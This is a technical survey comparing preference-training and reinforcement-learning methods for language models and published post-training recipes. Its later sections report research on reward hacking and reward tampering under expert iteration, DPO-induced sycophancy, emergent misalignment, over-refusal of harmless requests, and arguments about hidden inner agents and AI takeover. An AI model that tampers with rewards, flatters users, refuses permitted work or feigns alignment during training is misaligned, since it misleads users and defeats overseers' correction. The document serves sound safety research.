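A single average can't show whether a method works on unfamiliar prompts or narrows the range of a model's answers. Kirk and colleagues studied both questions in 2023. According to Janiak and colleagues' summary of the results, PPO generalised better than supervised fine-tuning to new kinds of prompt but produced less varied answers. The 2023 study did not establish whether DPO has the same effects.

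Janiak and colleagues extended the design to PPO, DPO, ORPO, KTO and best-of-16. They trained the original LLaMA 7B, released in early 2023, on AlpacaFarm's comparisons and about 10,800 safety examples. They used Llama 3.1 70B to compare the answers with reference answers on each quality separately. On a sample of 1,920 answers, its safety judgements matched those of human annotators 98.4% of the time.

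The table shows how often each model gave harmful information in response to harmful requests. The first column uses requests from the same source as the training data, and the other two use different collections.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
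| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

ORPO and KTO look close to PPO on familiar requests, but they failed many times as often as PPO on DataAdvisor's requests. Best-of-16 used the same reward model as PPO but improved much less on the supervised model. It can only choose among answers the supervised model writes, which keeps it within 1.8 nats of that model, whereas the team let PPO move up to about 6 nats away. The supervised stage included no safety data.

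DPO also did better than PPO at staying factual on unfamiliar instructions, as did KTO. But DPO and KTO were often wordier than the supervised model, while PPO tended to be more concise. DPO's long answers were somewhat useful when it refused a harmful request, because they often suggested a safer alternative. Janiak and colleagues judged that PPO balanced the two qualities best. The methods had similar combined diversity scores, but answers were less varied in meaning after every method except ORPO, according to a measure of semantic similarity.

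These results reflect how each method was configured more than the methods themselves. The team tuned PPO's KL penalty because larger divergences caused many false refusals. They also trained every policy for five passes through the data. Park and colleagues had found that ordinary DPO reached its best win rate on dialogue within a tenth of one pass, so five passes may have exaggerated DPO's wordiness. PPO's brevity also seems to depend on the data. AlpacaFarm's PPO model was wordy, and Janiak and colleagues suggest that the added safety examples made their PPO model less sensitive to length.

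More recent overviews still rely on the older experiments. In their 2026 tutorial, Zeng and colleagues use the 42% to 30% result from 2024 as their direct comparison of DPO and PPO, and conclude that reinforcement learning appears necessary to get the most from a language model. A result from one 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 as the judge, is weak support for such a general conclusion. The size of PPO's advantage on current models remains uncertain.

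### Why a separate reward model might help

Raheja and Pochhi attribute PPO's lead to coverage, saying that PPO outperforms DPO when the preference data are not diverse. This can't be the whole explanation, because PPO's lead in the 2024 comparison was as large on UltraFeedback, a diverse dataset, as on any other.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that it is strange for reward modelling followed by PPO to have any advantage over DPO. The reward model and new samples add no human judgements to the preference pairs that DPO uses, and the reward model may lose some of the information in those pairs. If optimisation is exact and the reward model can represent the same functions as the policy's implicit reward, both methods should produce the same policy.

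The team trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, both offline and online, with DPO's loss. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the original preference pairs picked the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, online training's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline training's. The experiment did not include PPO, so it tested the value of a reward model and new samples but not of PPO's update rule.

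The team then tested several explanations for the gap:

- **The KL penalty works better online.** Both versions used the same form of penalty, and the gap remained.
- **New samples make optimisation easier.** If so, adding more of them should help further, but nearly tripling the number of training examples with new prompts barely changed the win rate.
- **Reward models benefit more from varied data.** The team built a narrower dataset, containing only pairs written by the supervised model. A round of online training still improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO on those pairs.
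- **Reward models generalise better to new responses.** They did, but they were also more accurate on held-out pairs from the original dataset. The difference therefore begins before the policy writes anything unfamiliar.

Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Suppose a robot that knows where the walls are must learn to reach a hidden goal in a maze of 100 cells. Judging only requires knowing which cell is the goal, so there are 100 possible judges, but there are 4¹⁰⁰ possible policies, because a policy picks one of four directions in every cell. In standard learning theory, the number of examples needed grows with the natural logarithm of the number of possibilities, which is 4.6 for the judge and 139 for the policy. Once the robot has found the goal from examples, it can work out the route without further human help. Reinforcement learning does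 this second step in the pipeline, so the pipeline in effect considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

DPO has to learn the harder object directly. With β at 1 and no reference model, the optimal policy chooses its next token a, after a partial response s, in proportion to exp(Q(s,a)), where

$$Q(s,a) = \log\sum_{y\,\text{beginning with}\,s,a} e^{r(y)}$$

The sum covers every possible way of finishing the response after that token. A reward model scores one finished text, but the policy's probability for the first word of a summary must depend on the quality of every summary that could follow. Converting a reward into a policy is therefore a difficult planning problem, although converting a policy back into an implicit reward takes only a logarithm.

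In practice, the reward model and the policy usually have the same architecture and about the same number of parameters, so counting possible functions as in the maze would give neither an advantage. Swamy and colleagues reply that even a large network tends to need less data to learn a simple function. They report that reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as those of the policy's size, and that larger ones did no better, as evidence that judging summaries is simple.

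### When judging is as hard as writing

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when the judge is as complicated as the writer. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by shortening the summaries to two words, which leaves almost nothing to plan. Online training then improved the offline policy's win rate by only about 1 point. They next scored summaries of ordinary length with ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order. A perfect judge would need the reference for every post, and a model that had it could copy it. Online training gave no improvement here, although another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so there was room to improve.

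Both results match the prediction, but they also fit other explanations. A fixed dataset covers two-word summaries far better than long ones, so a coverage problem would also shrink for such short summaries. In the ROUGE-L test, a learned reward model cannot determine the reference for a new post, so any method that relies on the model should gain little. The account also predicts that the gap will disappear with enough preference data. The team saw no sign of this when it varied the dataset size, and suggests that even the full dataset was too small.

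In the graph puzzle of Razin, Lin and colleagues, a DPO policy recognised correct routes that it could not write. Having to represent a policy evidently does not always make a model a poor judge, which is a further difficulty for the account of why implicit rewards are less accurate. The result does not weaken the idea that a good policy is easier to find by optimising against a good judge than by learning it from preference pairs.

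### Which component is misspecified

A model is misspecified if it cannot represent the function it is supposed to learn. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) examines how the comparison changes when the reward model, the policy or both are misspecified.

The example that Gopalan and colleagues used against DPO, in which B is the best response but nearly all comparisons are between A and C, can illustrate all three cases. Their policy could raise A's logit only by lowering B's. The same restriction can apply to the reward model's scores instead, or to both models. With unlimited data and β at 1, the expected true rewards are:

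| Restricted component | Reward-model pipeline | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 1.42 | 0.85 |
| Reward model only | 0.85 | 1.58 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The first row is the original example. When only the reward model is restricted, the pipeline learns that B is the worst response and trains a capable policy to avoid it, while DPO does not use the reward model and reaches the true optimum. When the reward model and the policy are restricted in the same way, both methods give the same result. New human comparisons would help in that case, because equal numbers of all three comparisons raise the expected reward to 1.17 under either method.

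Language models are probably closest to the last case, since developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same network. Neither method would then have a built-in advantage with unlimited data. Swamy and colleagues' simplicity argument concerns limited data, so the pipeline could still do better in practice if the reward model needs fewer comparisons to become accurate. A developer can check part of this before running PPO by comparing how well the reward model and a DPO policy's implicit reward agree with held-out human judgements of the policy's own responses.

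## How published training recipes combine the methods

Developers mostly run these methods one after another, although experiments usually compare them as alternatives. A typical recipe starts with behaviour cloning on demonstrations, then trains on preference pairs and then applies reinforcement learning. Each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish full recipes for their leading models, so the evidence comes mainly from developers that release their models' weights.

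### From Llama 2 to Tülu 3

For its Llama 2 chat models (2023), Meta followed the InstructGPT pattern but added several rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning against its reward models between supervised fine-tuning and PPO. For Llama 3 (2024), it replaced PPO with DPO. In each of six rounds, Meta collected new human comparisons, fine-tuned the model on the responses a reward model ranked highest, and then ran DPO. This recipe kept a reward model but used no reinforcement learning, and the new comparisons kept DPO's data close to the current policy.

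The Allen Institute for AI used a different sequence for Tülu 3 (2024): supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiers. The institute then applied the same sequence to its own base models, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the last stage improved benchmark scores at both model sizes tested.

### What each stage of Olmo 3 added

The institute kept this order for Olmo 3 and published scores after every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two main versions: Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly.

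Think's supervised stage used about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning mostly written by larger open models. For many of the programming problems, the team sampled up to 16 solutions from one of those models and kept the ones that passed tests. This is rejection sampling from a teacher, although the recipe does not list it as a separate stage.

For DPO, the team used Geng and colleagues' delta learning approach. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote every chosen response, and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected response. The last stage used a version of GRPO with no KL penalty. Programs checked the answers to mathematics, coding and instruction-following prompts, while a language model judged the chat responses.

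The team also trained the 7-billion-parameter Think model with and without each of the last two stages. IFEval tests whether a response follows exact instructions, such as a word limit.

| Training | Average of 10 benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| Supervised, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Supervised, reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
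| Supervised, DPO, reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points to the average, reinforcement learning alone added 1.8, and the two together added 4.0, so their gains overlapped little on average. DPO helped most with programming, and reinforcement learning helped most with following instructions. The gains overlapped more on competition mathematics, where each method added about 5 points alone but the two together added only 6.6.

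These figures come from single runs. After reinforcement learning, the model that had also been trained with DPO scored 2.2 points higher, but about a third of that difference came from GPQA, the benchmark that varied most between repeated runs. This is therefore suggestive but not strong evidence that DPO is a useful preparation for reinforcement learning.

A second experiment tested whether cloning the chosen responses would work as well as DPO. A development version of the model averaged 70.3 after its supervised stage. Further cloning on the chosen responses lowered the average to 64.5 and reduced scores on all ten benchmarks, while DPO on the pairs raised the average to 72.9. The Qwen3 model that wrote the chosen responses averaged 83.2, so cloning a stronger model can still lower performance. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that these responses were worse than the demonstrations the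 model had already learned from. DPO also increased the share of AIME problems that the model solved in up to 32 attempts, even though its outputs became less varied, so it did more than make the model's usual solutions more reliable.

In the 32-billion-parameter models, the gains depend on the starting point. The team trained Think with reinforcement learning for 750 steps, then extended the run to 2,300 steps.

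| Benchmark | Think: supervised | Think: DPO | Think: RL, 750 steps | Think: RL, 2,300 steps | Instruct: supervised | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

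Instruct gained far more in mathematics from the last two stages than Think did. Think had already learned to reason at length from its demonstrations, so it had less room to improve.

On the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark, by contrast, DPO raised both models' scores and reinforcement learning then lowered them. After 2,300 steps, Think was back at its score from before DPO, although about a fifth of the reinforcement-learning prompts were general chat. The loss had no KL penalty to keep the policy close to the DPO model. The mix of prompts also matters. When the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on instruction-following prompts, its chat score fell as its IFEval score rose, whereas training on a mix of prompts preserved both.

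Benchmark averages can also miss changes in behaviour. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that Olmo 3 7B Instruct gave up correct answers under user pressure 12% of the time before its DPO stage and 32% after.

Another reason to run DPO before reinforcement learning is that it takes less computation. In the final reinforcement learning stage, generating responses took about five times as much computation as learning from them for the 32-billion-parameter Think model, and about 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter model. DPO uses stored pairs, so it can make some of the improvement before this stage begins.

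### DPO after reinforcement learning

A final round of DPO can restore chat quality if reinforcement learning has weakened it. Mistral used DPO this way for the reasoning versions of its 3, 8 and 14 billion parameter Ministral 3 models, which it trained with supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO, then online DPO (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026, *Ministral 3*). For the instruct versions, it went straight from supervised distillation to online DPO.

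In the online stage, the policy writes two responses to each prompt, and a pairwise reward model estimates the probability q that the first is better. Mistral uses this probability in the loss instead of declaring one response the winner. With m as the first response's implicit reward minus the second's, a loss of this kind is

$$L = -\,q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The loss is lowest when σ(m) equals q, so each pair has a finite target for the margin m. Ordinary DPO has no finite target when a pair has only one label. The target helps only if q is accurate, so Mistral also adjusts the reward model's confidence.

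Online sampling lets the trainer correct faults specific to the policy. For example, some of the models' responses repeated themselves endlessly, and Mistral automatically marked any such response as the loser. A fixed dataset from other models would probably contain few examples of this fault.

Mistral says that online DPO aligned models with human preferences significantly better than either supervised training or offline DPO, but it gives no figures for the effect of online DPO alone on the instruct models. Among the reasoning models, the chat scores of the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions improved substantially after online DPO. The 3-billion-parameter model did not improve significantly on public benchmarks, but Mistral released the DPO version because it did better in its own human evaluations.

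A model can also benefit indirectly from preference training given to its teacher. Mistral compared two versions of the teacher for the supervised stage, one with preference training and one without. The preference-trained teacher always produced a much better student, and the advantage remained after the student's own preference stage. Some of the apparent benefit of cloning may therefore come from the teacher's preference training.

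The Swiss Apertus project also puts DPO after reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, DPO and a final stage that aligns the model with a written charter. Reinforcement learning raised the IFEval scores of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models by 5.6 and 7.3 points. It also shortened the larger model's average chat response from 367 tokens to 253, but offline DPO then lengthened it to 495. Over the alignment stages, both models became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Putting preference training late risks leaving such side effects in the final model, because no long reinforcement-learning stage follows that might reverse them.

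*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) uses DPO much more narrowly, to address prompt injection, in which text given to a model contains instructions it should not follow. After supervised fine-tuning and five stages of GRPO against a reward model, the team trained on about 1,000 preference pairs concerning prompt injection, with 32 pairs per update, or roughly 31 updates. The team put this stage last so that general training could not undo its effects.

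These recipes give reasons for running DPO before reinforcement learning and for running it after, but neither the Olmo nor the Ministral team reports testing both orders on the same model. Apertus's stage-by-stage scores don't directly test the order either, because each stage's gain depends on the stages before it.

### Reinforcement learning as a source of demonstrations

Some recipes use reinforcement learning to train an intermediate model, which then generates fine-tuning data for the model that developers release. To build DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned its base model on a small set of worked solutions and applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems. It then sampled solutions from the resulting model, kept the good ones, and combined them with data for writing and other general tasks. DeepSeek fine-tuned the original base model on this collection of about 800,000 examples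 and finished with a second stage of reinforcement learning. It also used the collection to train smaller models.

This works like a round of expert iteration in which reinforcement learning, instead of tree search, produces the stronger expert. As in STaR and ReST-EM, the new model is trained from an earlier checkpoint, so the other changes that reinforcement learning made to the weights do not carry over.

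Tencent's *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a vision-language model for robots and other physical agents, follows DeepSeek's example. Its developers started with a few tens of thousands of reasoning examples, mainly to teach the format, and then used GRPO to improve the reasoning. The resulting policy wrote four solutions to each question in a large dataset that had answers but no reasoning. The team filtered them in three ways:

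- The final answer had to score above a threshold set for the type of task.
- A language model rejected reasoning that was incoherent, repetitive or unsupported by the image.
- The team favoured questions on which the four attempts tended to agree.

The last filter helps exclude lucky guesses. A model guessing among four options would get at least one of four attempts right 68% of the time, but all four right only 0.4% of the time.

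About a million solutions passed these filters. The team used behaviour cloning to train a model on these solutions and on examples that gave only an answer. They started from the pretrained checkpoint rather than the GRPO policy, because further training of that policy would have preserved its narrow range of responses. They ran this cycle once. Finally, they trained two copies of the resulting model with GRPO, one on tasks with graded rewards, such as pointing at an object, and one on tasks with mostly right-or-wrong answers, and merged their weights.

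The finished model averaged 65.6 across 38 benchmarks, compared with 57.2 for a small model from the previous generation. The evaluation does not show how much the rejection-sampled data contributed, because it compares complete models rather than checkpoints from successive stages, and the language model, vision encoder and training data also changed between generations.

Tencent also built its navigation data with DAgger, which records what an expert would do in the situations the learner itself reaches. The usual obstacle to DAgger is the cost of an expert who can answer at any moment, but in a simulated building a program can do this for free by computing the shortest path. The learner chose most of the moves early in each route, and the program chose more of them as the route went on. The program supplied the correct next actions whether it or the learner made the move.

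### Recipes from the second half of 2026

DPO and rejection sampling still appear as separate stages in recent reports. The examples below are too few to show how common each method is.

| Recipe | Stages after pretraining | DPO stage? | Rejection-sampling stage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Supervised, GRPO, cloning of filtered samples, GRPO | No | Yes |
| Apertus 1.5 | Supervised, reinforcement learning, DPO, charter alignment | Yes | No |
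| LLMON | Supervised, GRPO, DPO | Yes | No |
| Limite 1B | Distillation, DPO, reinforcement learning, short supervised stages | Yes | No |
| Zephyrus-R1 | Rejection sampling, reinforcement learning, or both in that order | No | Yes |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Supervised, on-policy distillation, reinforcement learning | No | No |

*Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model whose developers ran a short DPO stage before reinforcement learning, as in Olmo 3. They then added two short supervised stages on longer reasoning examples. After each one, they averaged the new weights with those of an earlier checkpoint. In their view, the supervised stages introduce particular abilities, which reinforcement learning then sharpens.

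*Zephyrus-R1* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about the weather by writing and running code. For cloning, the team used only attempts that received full marks from the verifier and called the tool required by the question at least once. They kept at most two attempts per question, preferring those with fewer errors and fewer steps. Before fine-tuning, the 27-billion-parameter model met both conditions in 55.0% of its attempts, against 31.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model, so the larger model had more successful attempts to learn from.

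Meta's recipe for *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) follows supervised fine-tuning with on-policy distillation and ends with reinforcement learning, using rewards from verifiers, reward models and completed tasks. It has no DPO stage and no separate rejection-sampling stage. Meta had replaced PPO with DPO for Llama 3, so this recipe returns to reinforcement learning for human preferences as well as for checkable tasks.

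## Effects on sycophancy, reward hacking and other unwanted behaviour

Developers mostly justify these recipes with benchmark scores, but the choice of method may also affect safety. A policy trained to maximise a score may learn to tell users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate (sycophancy), or to earn the score without doing the intended task (reward hacking). Leaving out the reward model and reinforcement learning might make a model safer, because a policy that only copies acceptable behaviour has no score to exploit.

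### The case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this reasoning to the most extreme outcome, human extinction. Their argument has three premises:

- Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from the people it imitates.
- No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did.
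- An advanced imitator will imitate people well.

An advanced model trained to imitate people is unlikely to seize control and let humanity die out, because that would be a very poor imitation of a person. Reinforcement learning instead pushes a model towards competence, whether or not it acts as a person would. Such a model might understand what its designers wanted and still choose actions for the reward they earn.

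Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which describe how a goal-directed process inside the imitator could take over its behaviour. David Krueger objects that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would", so a learner that favours simple explanations might adopt it. Cohen and Hutter reply that the rule has to fit all the data. People visibly plan imperfectly, and a rule on which they plan perfectly in a few contexts and normally in the rest is more complicated than one on which they always plan normally.

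Another objection adapts a 2019 argument by Hubinger and colleagues about reinforcement learning. An agent with its own goals might arise inside the network, imitate people during training to avoid being changed, and behave differently after release. Cohen and Hutter answer that the agent's only useful function during training would be to approve the output of the part that imitates people. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually remove the agent. They admit that this reply is not decisive, because it depends on the network's architecture and is harder to defend if the agent and the imitating part share parameters.

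The argument from what humans have never done is much weaker for ordinary faults than for extinction, because people flatter, bluff and cut corners, and an accurate imitation of them will too. Many developers also clone other models, as DeepSeek did when it trained small models on R1's solutions. The demonstrator's behaviour then comes partly from reinforcement learning, so what humans have never done is poor evidence about it. The argument also does not cover expert iteration, which uses a score to choose what to copy, or DPO, which has the same target as the KL-penalised reward objective.

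### Narrow demonstrations with broad effects

A model trained by imitation can also generalise badly from the behaviour it copies. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws and found that the models then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that later work produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by supervised fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. None of this training needs a reward, so the cloning loss alone can cause the problem.

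Estimates of how often emergent misalignment occurs vary widely. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and the cases were concentrated among DeepSeek and Qwen models with over 200 billion parameters. The result for the 70-billion-parameter Llama suggests that size is not the only factor. Measurement may explain some of the disagreement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the rate shifts substantially when different judges or thresholds score the same answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effect is uneven across questions, so an average depends on which questions the test includes. Researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects.

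Unwanted behaviour depends on the amount of training as well as the data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models mastered the target task before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping early prevented the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the task performance. Early stopping also limited the harm when Gekhman and colleagues trained a model on facts it did not know. Developers therefore need to test for unrelated bad behaviour during fine-tuning, since accuracy on the target task will not reveal it.

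### Why a KL penalty may not be enough

The usual KL penalty keeps the policy close to a clone of the demonstrators. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this may not restrain a strong optimiser. Cloning keeps KL(demonstrator‖clone) small, and the penalty limits KL(policy‖clone). Safety depends on KL(policy‖demonstrator), which can be large even when the other two are small.

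Suppose the demonstrators never take some harmful action, but the clone gives it a probability of 1%. The clone is then only 0.01 nats from the demonstrators. A policy that always takes the harmful action is infinitely far from the demonstrators, but 4.6 nats from the clone.

Even an ideal imitator leaves openings like this. In a new situation, it cannot be sure that people will behave as they did before, and if it favours simple explanations, it must take simple departures from their usual behaviour seriously. One such explanation is that people act normally until some new event occurs and then do whatever maximises the reward. If the extra rule takes Δ bits to describe, the idealised imitator in the paper's theorem gives it a weight of at least about 2^(−Δ). A policy that follows the rule after the event then has

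$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{imitator}) \;\le\; \Delta\log 2$$

For a 30-bit rule, the limit is 21 nats over the policy's whole lifetime, however long. More demonstrations help only by making the simplest event that has not yet happened more complicated to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows extremely slowly.

They tested part of the argument with Mixtral 8x7B as the imitator. PPO trained a policy to play a teacher in a conversation, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies and a fixed limit on the KL divergence for the whole conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and the sentiment model scored each empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used up much of the 20 nats. After that, the imitator assigned high probability to more silence,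 so continuing added little to the KL divergence. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons, and in 85% when the limit was 10 nats.

This policy was unhelpful but not dangerous. The theorem concerns an idealised imitator that nobody can compute, and the experiment did not test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple to describe. The concern still applies to DPO, which shares PPO's objective, and to expert iteration with enough rounds. A single round of best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to move a policy 10 nats, but eight rounds of best-of-4, each cloned perfectly, would move it about as far.

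Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the penalty against a more cautious imitator, which would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrators gives it, and would ask a person for help when those models' predictions differ. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) prove in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that events unlikely under the demonstrator have a bounded probability under such an imitator, and that its requests for help quickly become rarer. How to approximate this imitator in a real language model remains an open problem.

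### Expert iteration and reward hacking

In expert iteration, any bad answer the scorer accepts becomes a demonstration. Suppose a model solves a task honestly 30% of the time and exploits a flaw in the scorer 1% of the time. If the scorer accepts both, exploits make up 3% of the training data. Graded scores can make the problem much worse. If the exploit scores higher than any honest answer, best-of-16 sampling will select it for 15% of prompts in the first round and, with perfect cloning, for 92% in the second.

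In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues tested whether training on flawed rewards leads to worse behaviour than the training itself involved. They took models trained to be helpful but not harmless and used expert iteration and PPO to train them on a series of tasks with flawed rewards, beginning with sycophancy and moving on to more serious deception. Some of the models then tampered with their own reward, which none of the training tasks had involved.

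McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, repeated the series with GPT-4o mini, which had already undergone safety training. They compared two forms of expert iteration. In the standard form, the model made one attempt at each task. In the other, it saw its reward, reflected on how to improve and tried again, up to five times. Both forms had the same budget of generated tokens. The final tests allowed one attempt with no reflection.

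After standard expert iteration, the model never tampered with its reward, but two of the three runs ended early because they produced too few successful attempts to train on. With reflection, the model tampered in two of the three runs, though very rarely. Three small runs of each form are weak evidence that reflection makes the problem worse, but better evidence that expert iteration can make reward hacking generalise to a task outside its training data.

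The exploits came from the search, not the cloning. On one task, GPT-4o mini found no exploit in 10,000 separate attempts, but with reflection it found one in 2% of its attempts, before any fine-tuning. More capable models found exploits more often, up to 97% of the time. Expert iteration can then train a model to start with a strategy that it previously found only after several tries.

The tasks exaggerate the risk in ordinary training. Only an exploit could earn a high score, so every example that passed the filter was an exploit, whereas exploits would probably be a small fraction of the accepted examples in realistic training. The models also date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to what current models would do.

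### Sycophancy from neutral preference pairs

Preference training can produce sycophancy even when the data contain no visible examples of it. Blank and colleagues found that Olmo 3 7B gave up correct answers more often after its DPO stage, and they traced most of the increase to how developers had built the preference pairs. They asked each model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that it admit a mistake. The rate below is the average share of correct answers the model abandoned.

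| Training after the supervised stage | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| DPO on the full dataset | 32% |
| DPO on pairs from a strong and a weak model only | 35% |
| DPO on the same pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

The strong and weak models were the same two Qwen3 models that generated Olmo 3 Think's pairs, and their responses made up about half of the full dataset. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. Training on the judged pairs alone increased the rate less than half as much as training on the full dataset. The rate after the final reinforcement-learning stage was roughly the same as after DPO.

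The proposed explanation follows from the DPO loss. If model C writes every chosen response and model R writes every rejected one, the labels show only which model wrote which response. The implicit reward that best predicts those labels is log(p_C(y|x)/p_R(y|x)), up to a constant for each prompt, so the ideal policy is

$$\pi(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{ref}(y|x)\left(\frac{p_C(y|x)}{p_R(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

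The policy therefore learns everything that distinguishes the two teachers, including traits that nobody meant to reward. The larger Qwen model abandoned correct answers 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. However, the formula applies only to the prompts in the data. Those prompts contain almost no arguments over facts, so the policy must have generalised the trait to a new kind of conversation.

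To test this, the team trained 15 student policies on responses from different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so some of this relationship may reflect other differences between large and small teachers.

The team found little support for the simpler explanation that the data favour agreement with the user. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and the model gave up a correct answer in none of them. Chosen responses agreed with the user's view slightly less often (5.9%) than rejected ones (6.4%). When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, it was chosen 10.6% of the time.

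Filtering out up to 60,000 pairs whose effect on the model's internal activations most resembled the change towards sycophancy did not lower the rate either. About 75,000 random pairs from the strong and weak models were enough to reproduce the full effect. The signal therefore seems to be spread thinly across the data, and changing the teachers is more promising than looking for bad examples.

Both the training method and the preference data contributed to the increase in sycophancy. Cloning the chosen responses produced less than half of DPO's increase, while six other preference losses, including KTO, IPO and SimPO, increased sycophancy at least as much as DPO did, so the contrast between chosen and rejected responses matters. DPO's effect also depended on the data. The sycophancy rate fell slightly with Tülu 3's original judged pairs but more than doubled with pairs from the strong and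 weak Qwen models. The experiments did not include PPO with a reward model trained on the same pairs, which could learn the same difference between the teachers. All the students had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the tests covered only one form of sycophancy.

### Safety training for reasoning models

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared cloning, a preference method and reinforcement learning as ways to stop reasoning models from complying with harmful requests. The table shows scores on two safety benchmarks, from 0 to 1 where higher is safer, and accuracy on AIME 2024 as a check on reasoning. R2D-R1, SafeChain and STAR-1 are datasets of reasoning about safety. The 7B model is a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the 8B model is Qwen3.

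| Training | 7B: AttaQ | 7B: AIR-Bench | 7B: AIME | 8B: AttaQ | 8B: AIR-Bench | 8B: AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3% | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2% |
| Cloning, SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 42.6% | 0.49 | 0.29 | 67.6% |
| Cloning, R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 39.6% | 0.75 | 0.43 | 60.1% |
| Preference method, R2D-R1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 41.7% | 0.79 | 0.55 | 68.3% |
| Cloning, STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7% |
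| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5% | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2% |

Reinforcement learning scored highest in every column, but the choice of dataset mattered more than the method. Cloning raised the 7B model's AttaQ score by 0.39 with STAR-1 and not at all with SafeChain, while reinforcement learning beat the best cloned model by only 0.02. The demonstrations also have to suit the model. STAR-1's demonstrations came from DeepSeek-R1, the 7B model's teacher, and cloning them raised the AttaQ score of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02.

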